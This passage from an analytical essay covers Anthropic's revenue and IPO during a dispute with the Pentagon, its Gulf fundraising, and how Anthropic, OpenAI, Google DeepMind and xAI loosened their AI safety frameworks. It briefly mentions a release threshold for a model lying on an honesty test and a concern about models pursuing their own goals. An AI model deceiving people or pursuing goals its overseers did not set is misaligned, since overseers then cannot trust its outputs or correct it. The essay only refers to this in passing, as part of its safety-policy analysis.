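Anthropic's early backers were also unusually likely to tolerate a costly refusal. Mathews notes that many had ties to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good, and that the company has a strong base of European investors, who tend to have less sympathy for the Pentagon. Investors who thought the founders' safety views were bad for business could have put their money elsewhere. Other developers' investors may be less patient.

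### Valuation and revenue during the dispute

In an earlier political fight, after David Sacks attacked Anthropic in October 2025, Amodei published a statement saying that the company's run-rate revenue had risen from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. He also wrote that there were "products we will not build and risks we will not take", even for money. 404 Media thought the statement was clearly meant to calm investors. If so, investors' worries affected the tone, since Amodei stressed how much the company and the administration agreed on, but he did not withdraw any safety line.

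Anthropic's run-rate revenue reached about $19 billion by March 4, 2026, according to a Reuters source, up from $14 billion in mid-February. On June 1 the company announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 registration statement.

Anthropic's actual revenue also grew very quickly. An amended S-1 lists $11.6 billion for the second quarter and $17.0 billion for the third, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). First-half revenue was $16.3 billion, so first-quarter revenue was $4.7 billion, slightly more than the total for all of 2025.

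Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18 and offered 980 million of them, nearly all sold by the company itself (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, beating the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The price was above the range Anthropic had proposed and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026).

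Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that the shares closed their first day just over $97, 17% above the offer price, although American stock indexes hit seven-month lows. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives a lower valuation than Oreskovic's $1.5 trillion even though the price had risen, so the two must have used different share counts. A broader count usually includes shares that employees and others are due to receive later. Using the share count behind the $1.5 trillion figure, the closing price implies a valuation of about $1.75 trillion.

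| Date | State of the dispute | Valuation | Yearly pace of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-February 2026 | Two weeks before the refusal | $380 billion | $14 billion |
| Early March | Designation | No new figure | $19 billion |
| Late May | Pentagon exclusion in force, wider ban blocked | $965 billion | $47 billion |
| November 18 | Exclusion upheld, rehearing requested | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion (third quarter times four) |

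### Why the growth does not show that defiance paid

The growth rates give some support to the claim that Anthropic benefited commercially from its defiance. Run-rate revenue rose by about 24% a month during the nine months Amodei described, and by about 20% a month from then until mid-February. Between mid-February and late May, while the government was punishing Anthropic, it rose by about 41% a month.

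But most of the first jump in revenue probably came from customers who would have bought Claude anyway. Reuters published the $19 billion figure six days after Amodei's public refusal, and few businesses choose a supplier that quickly. Consumers act faster, but Anthropic would have needed about 21 million new subscribers to Claude's basic paid plan, at $20 a month, to add $5 billion a year.

Spending data also show that the surge began before Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, which he did with two days left in February. Ramp, which sells expense-management software, tracks the share of its business customers that pay for each developer's products. In *How did Anthropic do it?*, Ramp economist Ara Kharazian reported that Anthropic's share rose by 4.9 percentage points that month, its largest monthly gain until then, to 24.4%. Among businesses buying AI for the first time, Anthropic was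 already winning about 70% of its contests with OpenAI.

In March, the month of the designation, Anthropic's share rose 6.3 points to 30.6%, according to Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026). That gain was 1.4 points larger than February's. If Anthropic would otherwise have repeated February's gain, the dispute added at most 1.4 points, since better products may explain some of the difference. OpenAI's share barely changed in March, so businesses were not leaving it in large numbers over its Pentagon contract. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April, with 34.4% against 32.3%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Anthropic's gain that month slowed to 3.8 points.

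Kharazian partly credits Anthropic's image. He considered its coding tool and OpenAI's roughly comparable, and OpenAI's was cheaper, but customers still preferred Anthropic's. He suggested that Claude had become "cool", partly because the Pentagon dispute sharpened the contrast between the two companies. That is plausible, especially for consumers, but he was guessing. Programmers may have liked Claude better than the benchmarks would predict.

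He also concluded that businesses had "shrugged off" the government's threat. That was probably true of Ramp's customers as a group, but Ramp counts paying businesses, not lost revenue. A contractor that stopped using Claude on one Pentagon project but kept it everywhere else would still count as a customer. The total could also hide heavy losses among military suppliers.

Anthropic's revenue is an even poorer guide because the company was short of computing power. Kharazian wrote that it was turning away business. Such a company can lose some customers to political pressure and sell the freed capacity to others, so its revenue hardly changes. It can also attract many would-be customers without being able to sell them much. Anthropic's sales in the spring of 2026 depended partly on how quickly it could add computing power, which had nothing to do with the Pentagon.

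The slower growth in the third quarter also suggests that products mattered more than politics. Revenue rose 47% over the quarter, about 14% a month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to several unpopular models, customers' concerns about how long Anthropic kept their data, and a strong new model from OpenAI. Anthropic was still fighting the government that quarter and won its case before Judge Lin, but customers who admired its stance could buy a better product elsewhere.

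No other company is a close enough comparison to show what would have happened if Anthropic had given in. OpenAI signed with the Pentagon, but it depends more on consumers and faced its own backlash. Google sells many other things. A better test would compare Anthropic's sales to military contractors with its sales to similar businesses that do no Pentagon work, before and after February 27. A payments company could probably make this comparison, but nobody has published one.

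Between February and May, Anthropic's valuation rose more slowly than its run-rate revenue. At February's multiple of 27 times revenue, May's run-rate revenue of $47 billion would have implied a valuation of about $1.28 trillion, roughly $310 billion more than the actual valuation. Political risk could explain some of that gap, but investors normally pay a lower multiple as a company gets bigger and its growth becomes harder to sustain, so $310 billion is far too high an estimate of what the dispute cost.

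### How share prices respond to political attacks

Anthropic had no public share price when Trump and Hegseth attacked it, but economists have studied listed companies in a similar position, mostly those that Trump criticized on Twitter. In these event studies, they estimate how a share would normally have moved on the day of the event, given the movement of the whole market, and treat the rest of the change as the event's effect. Averaging over many events reduces the noise.

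Born, Myers and Clark (2017), in *Trump Tweets and the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, studied Trump's tweets about ten listed companies between his election in November 2016 and his inauguration. Shares rose on the day of a positive tweet and fell on the day of a negative one. The effect was no longer statistically significant within five trading days. They concluded that small traders were probably reacting to messages that contained little new information about the businesses.

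*Do Investors Care about Presidential Company-Specific Tweets?* (Ge, Kurov and Wolfe, 2019) covered a longer period and found that a tweet moved a company's share price by about 0.8% on average. The effect was larger before the inauguration than after, perhaps because investors learned that most tweets led to nothing. *Under His Thumb* (Brans and Scholtens, 2020) found that share prices fell after strongly negative tweets but did not respond significantly to supportive ones.

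A fall of 0.8% would have taken about $3 billion off Anthropic's February valuation, less than a quarter of the earlier model's smaller loss of $13 billion. But Trump usually took no action after these tweets, which complained, for example, about where a company was building a factory. Anthropic received a government-wide ban and a formal designation, so the tweet studies probably understate what a listed company in its position would have lost at first.

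Tesla faced a more credible threat. On June 5, 2025, Trump threatened to end the government contracts and subsidies of Elon Musk's companies, and Tesla's shares fell by about 14%. The same percentage fall would have taken $53 billion off Anthropic's valuation in February, well within the model's range of $13 billion to $81 billion. But this was a single day's fall in one company's shares, and investors were also worried about the loss of tax credits for electric cars and about Musk's attention to his business. Tesla recovered most of the loss within about a week, as the quarrel between Trump and Musk cooled.

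These effects were mostly brief, so a board that looks only at long-run value should give little weight to a hostile post, but executives may find that difficult. Anthropic's employees and directors can now see how an official's remark affects the share price the same afternoon, and so can the official. A private company's valuation changes only when it sells shares, which may have made the attacks in March easier to ignore.

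### What Anthropic told buyers of its shares

In its S-1, Anthropic attributes much of its political risk to its own opinions. The company wrote that its public positions and its executives' statements had attracted "criticism from influential political figures", Stanciuc reported. It did not name Trump, who had mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel" in September. It warned that it could be "disproportionately or selectively targeted" over its positions on AI safety, according to Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), and that regulators might act against it but not against similar competitors.

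The filing warned that the Commerce Department could restore June's export controls and that antitrust officials might examine Anthropic's deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. It also noted that the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry. Nolan counts possible nationalization among the political risks in the filing as well. A hostile official could hurt Anthropic in several ways without mentioning surveillance or weapons, and an antitrust case would look like normal law enforcement even if the official had chosen Anthropic for its politics.

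The passage on lost business is surprisingly mild. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports the company's warning that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the February order and the designation. In March its executives had told a court that the damage could reach billions of dollars. By October Anthropic had seven months of sales to examine, and a company that describes a large existing loss as only a possibility risks misleading investors. The word "may" therefore suggests that the losses were small compared with total revenue, or that Anthropic could not separate them from other changes in its sales.

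Anthropic states on the opening pages of its S-1 that the regulator does not check whether the warnings are accurate. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) describes warnings about policy changes as routine, particularly for government contractors. Anthropic's risk section was 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta and 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026), but length alone is evidence of little more than caution.

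Specific warnings are better evidence than general ones. Anthropic based its warning that something similar might happen again on two events that had already happened, the Pentagon designation and the June export controls. But a company that had quietly given up a safety line to please officials could publish the same list of risks.

SpaceX, which owns xAI and its Grok model, held its own share sale in June and also discussed its relationships with government. According to Gizmodo, SpaceX's warnings about AI covered damage to its reputation and a backlash from advertisers, while Anthropic was expected to discuss public opposition to AI itself. Political risk is therefore not limited to developers that set safety lines. Unlike SpaceX, Anthropic expects trouble because of its views on safety, and it could reduce that trouble by changing those views or keeping quiet about them. The comparison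 is rough because SpaceX earns much of its money from rockets and satellites.

Disclosure may also help a company hold a safety line. Shareholders who bought after reading about Anthropic's public benefit duty and its plans to keep speaking out will find it harder to complain that the company put its principles ahead of profit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* raises the possibility that some investors paid less for the shares because of these disclosures.

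Mowshowitz reads the filing less generously. He thinks Anthropic tried to sound like a normal company and played down how much it would give up for safety. A company selling shares has reason to do that, so the tone is weak evidence that its intentions have changed. The tone could still matter later if shareholders who were promised a fairly normal company object to an expensive pause.

Anthropic's spending plans could make the next dispute more dangerous. By November it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, almost all for computing, according to Rijo. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace, though the payments are spread over many years. Mills notes that some contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, and that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. These commitments would make a sudden loss of sales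 hard to absorb. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the share sale, by Mowshowitz's count, so it could survive a bad year. But if growth stopped, the company would find political risk harder to withstand than it did in March.

### Gulf money

The clearest case of Anthropic changing one of its lines because of investors' money involved no American official. In 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake in Anthropic, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. Amodei had also argued publicly that democracies should stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI.

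In July 2025 Amodei told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message and published extracts in *Leaked Memo* (Robison, 2025). Amodei admitted that the investment would probably enrich dictators and said he was "not thrilled about it". But he estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and he thought Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from the company's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

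He tried to keep part of the line by still objecting to building the largest AI data centers in the Gulf, because they would give authoritarian governments direct control over something powerful. He wanted the investment to be purely financial. He also saw that investors could gain influence without any formal rights, since a fund that might join the next round has some soft power over a company that needs the money. He intended to raise as much as possible while refusing any other demands from investors.

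Competition explains the change better than the other possible causes. Rivals had already taken Gulf money, and Amodei complained that Anthropic had failed to persuade the industry to stay out and now had to compete on the industry's terms. Anthropic used nearly the same argument seven months later, when it removed its pause commitment. Amodei's explanation is fairly believable because it was embarrassing and he wrote it for his own staff. He also expected outsiders to accuse the company of hypocrisy. The change falls between an open reversal and a quiet revision, because he explained it frankly to employees but the public learned of it from a leak.

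The original line was weaker than a usage policy, because Anthropic seems never to have published a rule against Gulf investors. It had ruled out Saudi Arabia in particular, and the memo concerned two other countries. On a strict reading, the company arguably broke no promise. But employees evidently saw the decision as a change of position, or Amodei would not have needed to defend it at such length.

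Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, helped lead the $30 billion round in February 2026. Neither is publicly known to have tried to influence Anthropic's safety policies, although private pressure would be hard to see.

Anthropic's fundraising may have helped it refuse the Pentagon. Two weeks before Hegseth's deadline, the company had raised 150 times the maximum value of the contract he was threatening to cancel. A developer short of cash would have found it much harder to refuse. Anthropic had some of the money because it had relaxed its position on who could invest.

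## How safety frameworks and voluntary pledges were loosened

Anthropic removed the pause commitment from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in the same week that it refused to drop two limits on military use. The Pentagon is not known to have asked about the pause commitment. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI had loosened their frameworks in 2025 without any comparable fight with the government.

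### How an if-then framework works

Under an if-then framework, a developer tests each new model for the dangerous capabilities listed in the framework. If the model has one, or if the tests can't rule it out, the developer needs stricter safeguards before going further.

Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, combines classifiers that block dangerous requests with better protection for a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic described the second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and above largely undefined. It expected that no single company could put some of the later safeguards in place alone, and hoped that governments would be ready to help by then.

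In the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing new ones, whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public promise not to train or release models that could cause "catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

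Anthropic's promise always had an exception, and Williams and Freund describe how it widened. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge how dangerous the situation was and press the US government to regulate.

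### What replaced the pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. At higher levels, the old policy required security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing the model weights. That requirement is now a recommendation to the industry.

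Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, one that could dramatically speed up AI research, in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained that risk, it must wait until it can match them.

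Anthropic's new policy reverses what happens when the company is unsure about its rivals. The old policy required it to hold back unless it could point to a less careful competitor. Now it may go ahead unless it has good evidence about what its competitors are doing, which is hard to get because they keep their unreleased models secret. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether either situation applies.

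In exchange, the company agreed to disclose more. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models, including some it uses only internally. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it grades itself on but does not promise to meet. If it justifies going ahead mainly by citing the risks rivals already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report.

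Anthropic was much more open about this change than most developers, but not completely open. Its announcement never uses the word "pause". The change log entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long and refers readers to that announcement, while the entry for version 2.0 is several paragraphs long. Anthropic links to marked-up comparisons for several smaller revisions but not for this one. The new version also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for that.

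### When the rewrite began

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, began pushing for it in February 2025, five months before Anthropic signed its agreement with the Pentagon and a year before Hegseth's ultimatum. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* dates the wording of one goal in the new roadmap to February 19, 2026, so at least part of the package existed five days before Hegseth met Amodei. The ultimatum therefore cannot have caused the rewrite. The wider dispute might have affected when Anthropic published it, though nothing public suggests that it did.

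The early start is also slightly embarrassing for Anthropic. When it reissued the old promise in May 2025, the person who would lead the rewrite had been arguing for three months that the company should abandon it. This was not necessarily dishonest, since companies discuss many changes they never make, but anyone relying on the promise that May would have wanted to know about it.

Broader political influence is harder to rule out. Karnofsky began his push within weeks of President Trump revoking his predecessor's AI safety requirements. He said his main reason was flaws in the policy's design, and he regarded the lack of regulation as old news by 2026. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, gave politics more weight, writing that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like at this point".

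### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic's first reason was that its test results were unclear, and biology was its main example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models were also available by the time such studies finished.

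Anthropic's second reason was the "anti-regulatory political climate". Its third was that it might be unable to meet its own higher requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organization RAND that described security against the most capable governments as "currently not possible". A company that had promised such security would have to stop development for years or break that promise.

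All three relied on an argument about rivals. Anthropic wrote that if one careful developer pauses while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. In the earlier model, this means that q, the chance that a rival would do the same thing anyway, is close to 1. Anthropic also argued that a pause could make the world more dangerous, which the model doesn't include.

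The old promise may also have distorted Anthropic's judgment. Announcing that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to stop, which gave its staff a strong incentive to conclude that the model had not. Williams and Freund take this concern seriously and compare three choices: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They reluctantly prefer the third.

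Their conclusion seems right if Anthropic was never going to pause. But the argument about rivals supports a smaller change than the one Anthropic made. The October 2024 exception already let Anthropic follow a reckless competitor past a threshold. Version 3.0, as Mowshowitz points out, also lets it cross the threshold first, unless it can show that it is well ahead. If every leading developer reasons this way, each will cite the others to justify continuing.

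### A promise that failed as it began to bind

Anthropic benefited from the old promise. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic like a sailor tied to a mast. When an outsider complained that the conditions for a pause were vague, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that they were "very clear" and suggested the outsider had not read the policy. Mowshowitz, who collected these exchanges, argues that people relied on the promise when deciding whether to support the company. He also thinks that announcing the change early was much better than quietly breaking the promise later.

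The policy's history supports the criticism better than the quotations do. Anthropic loosened a requirement shortly before it would have mattered on three occasions:

- The 2023 policy committed Anthropic to define its tests for the next level by the time it built models at the current one. Anthropic dropped this on March 31, 2025, and switched on ASL-3 in May.
- On May 14, 2025, the same month, it narrowed what ASL-3 security had to withstand. The standard had already excluded the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders.
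- On February 10, 2026, it judged that its newest model could not yet do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold.

Anthropic gave a reason each time, and some of the reasons are good. For example, it argued that the main danger at ASL-3 came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, which theft by an employee would hardly affect. The third case is also weaker evidence than it looks, because crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, and it had already published a similar report voluntarily. But a developer that discovered its mistaken rules at random times would sometimes do so long before those rules became burdensome. The timing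 fits time inconsistency, but it also fits the more innocent explanation that people examine a rule most carefully when they are about to apply it.

### How Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI changed their frameworks

A year before version 3.0, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry in the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework. It added that its own adoption of the framework's measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

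OpenAI followed in April 2025. Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, it could release only models it rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

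OpenAI's clause is tighter than Anthropic's version 3.0 in one way, because OpenAI can use the clause only after a rival has released something. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the company had narrowed its promise to test fine-tuned models (those given extra training for a particular purpose) but left this out of its list of changes.

The softening is easiest to see with the old and new wording together:

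| Framework | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 to February 2026 | No training or release of dangerous models without adequate safeguards | "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally", about the industry-wide safeguards |
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | Release only at "medium" risk or lower | "We may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system |
| Google DeepMind, during 2025 | Three named bodies oversee decisions about risk | An "appropriate governance function" |
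| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside experts will test safeguards | Outside experts "may" see unredacted publications |
| Anthropic, February to July 2026 | "Separate internal reviewers will provide comprehensive feedback" on Risk Reports | "We will solicit comprehensive internal feedback" |

The last change is small, but it shows what a change log can leave out. In its log, Anthropic recorded a revision to how it used internal feedback and called the update mostly a clarification. It did not mention that the reviewers no longer had to be separate.

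Anthropic's other revisions since February have tightened its policy in some places and loosened it in others, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In July it promised to show fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, instead of to all staff with ordinary clearance. It also committed to disclosing when it had redacted something.

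The roadmap suggests that goals can still produce work even when there is no penalty for missing them. In February Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program, which pays people who find such flaws. It reported success in October, almost three months early. Some other goals were easier, including one met by April that only required launching certain security research projects.

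### The White House pledges

AI companies made their first joint promises in the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration announced in July 2023. Seven companies signed first, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and nine more joined later. The eight commitments included testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights, sharing information about risks and marking AI-generated content.

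In early 2025, weeks after Trump took office, Anthropic removed a list of these commitments from its website without announcing the change. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, noticed the removal, as Wiggers reported for TechCrunch in *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* (2025). Anthropic then said it still stood by the commitments and would add a section to the site showing how its work matched them.

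This is a clear case of quiet revision, though Anthropic removed the page without withdrawing the promises. Competition explains this change less well than any other in the period. A pause commitment can cost a developer months of revenue, but keeping an old list on a website has almost no commercial downside unless the company worries about who might read it. That makes anticipatory compliance plausible, but Anthropic left up another Biden-era pledge, about sexual images made with AI, which it would probably have removed too if it had wanted to hide its dealings with the previous administration. Anthropic may simply have been reorganizing the site.

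### What two scoring studies measured

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed scoring guide based on the eight commitments to grade all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

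The 11 companies that scored zero may still have protected their models. Security teams have good reasons to keep their methods private, and the study gave no credit for undisclosed measures. The scores are therefore stronger evidence that outsiders could not check the promise than that the companies had broken it.

Stelling and colleagues, who work with the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents kill people. The criteria covered how a developer identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%, with a median of 18%. A framework combining the best parts of all twelve would have reached only 52%, so the low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Even so, most developers had not said how much risk they would accept or what would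 make them stop.

Neither study can show whether a developer follows its framework, because scoring the text does not reveal lapses in practice. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported several lapses, which it considered very low risk. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities.

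A precise rule can also be lenient. xAI's August 2025 framework said that a model should lie less than half the time on a particular honesty test before release. Document scoring also has trouble with a revision like version 3.0, which removed a promise to pause and added disclosures, because the scorer has to decide how far the disclosures make up for the lost promise.

### What the four checks suggest about the causes

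| Change | Threat beforehand | Reason given | Similar changes by others | Cost of not changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic widens its exception for rivals, October 2024 | None known | More flexibility | Google DeepMind and OpenAI, later | None yet |
| Google DeepMind makes promises depend on rivals, February 2025 | None known | Some safeguards do little unless everyone adopts them | Anthropic, earlier | Delays if rivals did less |
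| Anthropic removes the White House page, early 2025 | None known, but a new president | None until asked | None known | Almost nothing |
| Anthropic narrows ASL-3 and drops a deadline for new tests, spring 2025 | None known | Old rules were too rigid or covered unlikely threats | No close match | Security work due within weeks |
| OpenAI adds its clause on rivals, April 2025 | None known | A rival might release without safeguards | Anthropic and Google DeepMind, earlier | Sales lost to a less careful rival |
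| Google DeepMind and xAI soften wording, 2025 | None known | None that was clear | Each other | Small, mostly less room to maneuver |
| Anthropic drops its pause commitment, February 2026 | Yes, over different terms | Unclear tests, politics and rivals | Google DeepMind, a year earlier | Possibly a very long pause |

Competition explains most of these changes better than fear of officials does. Within about six months, three developers made their promises depend on rivals' behavior, and the first did so while Joe Biden was still president. No official is known to have asked for any of the changes. If political risk explains any of them, it is probably the website edit.

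The third check is weaker here than it looks, because companies that nobody had threatened still operated in the same political climate. After January 2025, a developer could weaken its safety framework and expect the federal government to ignore the change. This political climate removed a penalty for dropping safety promises, which is different from threatening developers for keeping them. California's fines for breaking a published framework may add to the problem, since a developer can avoid them by promising less.

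### The November 2026 test

Anthropic's AI research threshold was the first important test of the rewritten policy. Under version 3.4, the company meets the threshold if its models become able to replace its entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost. It would also meet the threshold if it were to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation of research plausibly a large part of the reason.

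Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. Suppose computing power normally triples in a year and better methods make each unit of it three times as useful. Progress is then ninefold a year, and doubling the rate would make it 81-fold, because the second ninefold gain multiplies the first.

The independent evaluator METR found signs of such a change. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On November 9 Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*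 that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns where the company's research is heading.

Under Anthropic's policy, meeting the threshold required the company to delay only in the two situations involving competitors. The policy also called for ambitious security research, AI monitoring of all important development work, thorough checks of the company's models' behavior, and Risk Reports with outside review. That review was mandatory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requested it, or if a report covered a "highly capable" model and Anthropic had redacted so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic had said that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold, so it could argue that only a request from the Trust would make a review mandatory at that point.

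The old policy had a threshold for the same kind of acceleration, and passing it would have required much stronger safeguards or a pause. Anthropic dropped the promise perhaps a year or less before it would have become very hard to keep. But its announcement somewhat supports Karnofsky's side. Defenders of the rewrite had predicted that the company would assess its models more honestly if a bad result no longer forced it to stop, and it then declared the threshold met on the basis of expectations alone. It had other reasons to do so, since it was about to sell shares. Omitting a known risk could have led to lawsuits, and fast-improving research attracts investors.

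Twenty days later Anthropic paused, at least in part. It stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. By early December the pause was only days old, too recent to meet his condition yet.

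The pause is narrower than the one Anthropic used to promise, which covered training as well as release. Anthropic could still use unreleased models for its own research, which is the activity its threshold concerns. It also made no commitment to keep the pause in place. On December 2 it still listed version 3.4, from July, as its current policy, so it could end the pause at any time.

Political risk may have encouraged the pause, judging by the four checks. The government had forced Anthropic to withdraw models in June, and a company that fears another such order has a reason to be careful before one comes. But Anthropic's stated reason was safety, and its threshold announcement is enough to explain the pause. Shareholders evidently did not prevent the pause, which came 12 days after Anthropic priced its shares.

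### Proposals for joint limits

If developers loosen their promises mainly in response to one another, limits that apply to all of them might last longer. Amodei announced the pause in an essay that also called for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic also planned to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company with about the same access as its own risk assessors.

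Until the pause, going by Mowshowitz's reading of its S-1, Anthropic seemed willing to let the evaluators in on its own but to slow down only if the whole industry did.

On the day Anthropic announced its pause, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick.

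Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that relying on it would push developers toward reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which can give a model new abilities without making it much better at predicting text.

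A joint limit would lower q, because refusing to build something prevents more if rivals refuse too. But competitors that agree to hold back products may break competition law unless a government approves the arrangement, and officials who see AI as a race with China may dislike a slowdown even more than they dislike one company's conditions.

The twenty companies that signed the Seoul pledge in 2024 each chose their own thresholds and judged their own compliance, so when one weakened its framework, the others had no agreed standard to hold it to. A shared standard would fill that gap, but the companies would also need to trust each other's measurements. Outside evaluators could help if they can publish what they find. When METR examined Anthropic in the fall, it could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence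 could speed up other developers. A rival deciding whether to slow down would have had to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of that evidence.

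## Who controls the company: restructurings at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic's new shareholders could not have voted down its November pause, even unanimously. At most listed companies, shareholders elect the directors, who can replace a chief executive for giving up too much revenue. Anthropic reserved most of that power for its founders and a trust with no financial stake in the company.

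Investors without votes can still refuse to invest more or attach conditions to new money. OpenAI's investors did this in 2024 and 2025, when the company wanted to stop being a charity's subsidiary.

### OpenAI's funding deadlines

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a "capped-profit" subsidiary in 2019 to raise money for computing. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission, not to the investors.

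OpenAI's board used its control on November 17, 2023, when it fired Altman for not being "consistently candid". He returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). An independent review blamed a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety, so the firing did not test a safety line. But the board lost despite having full legal control. Microsoft had offered to hire the employees, and without them the directors would have controlled very little.

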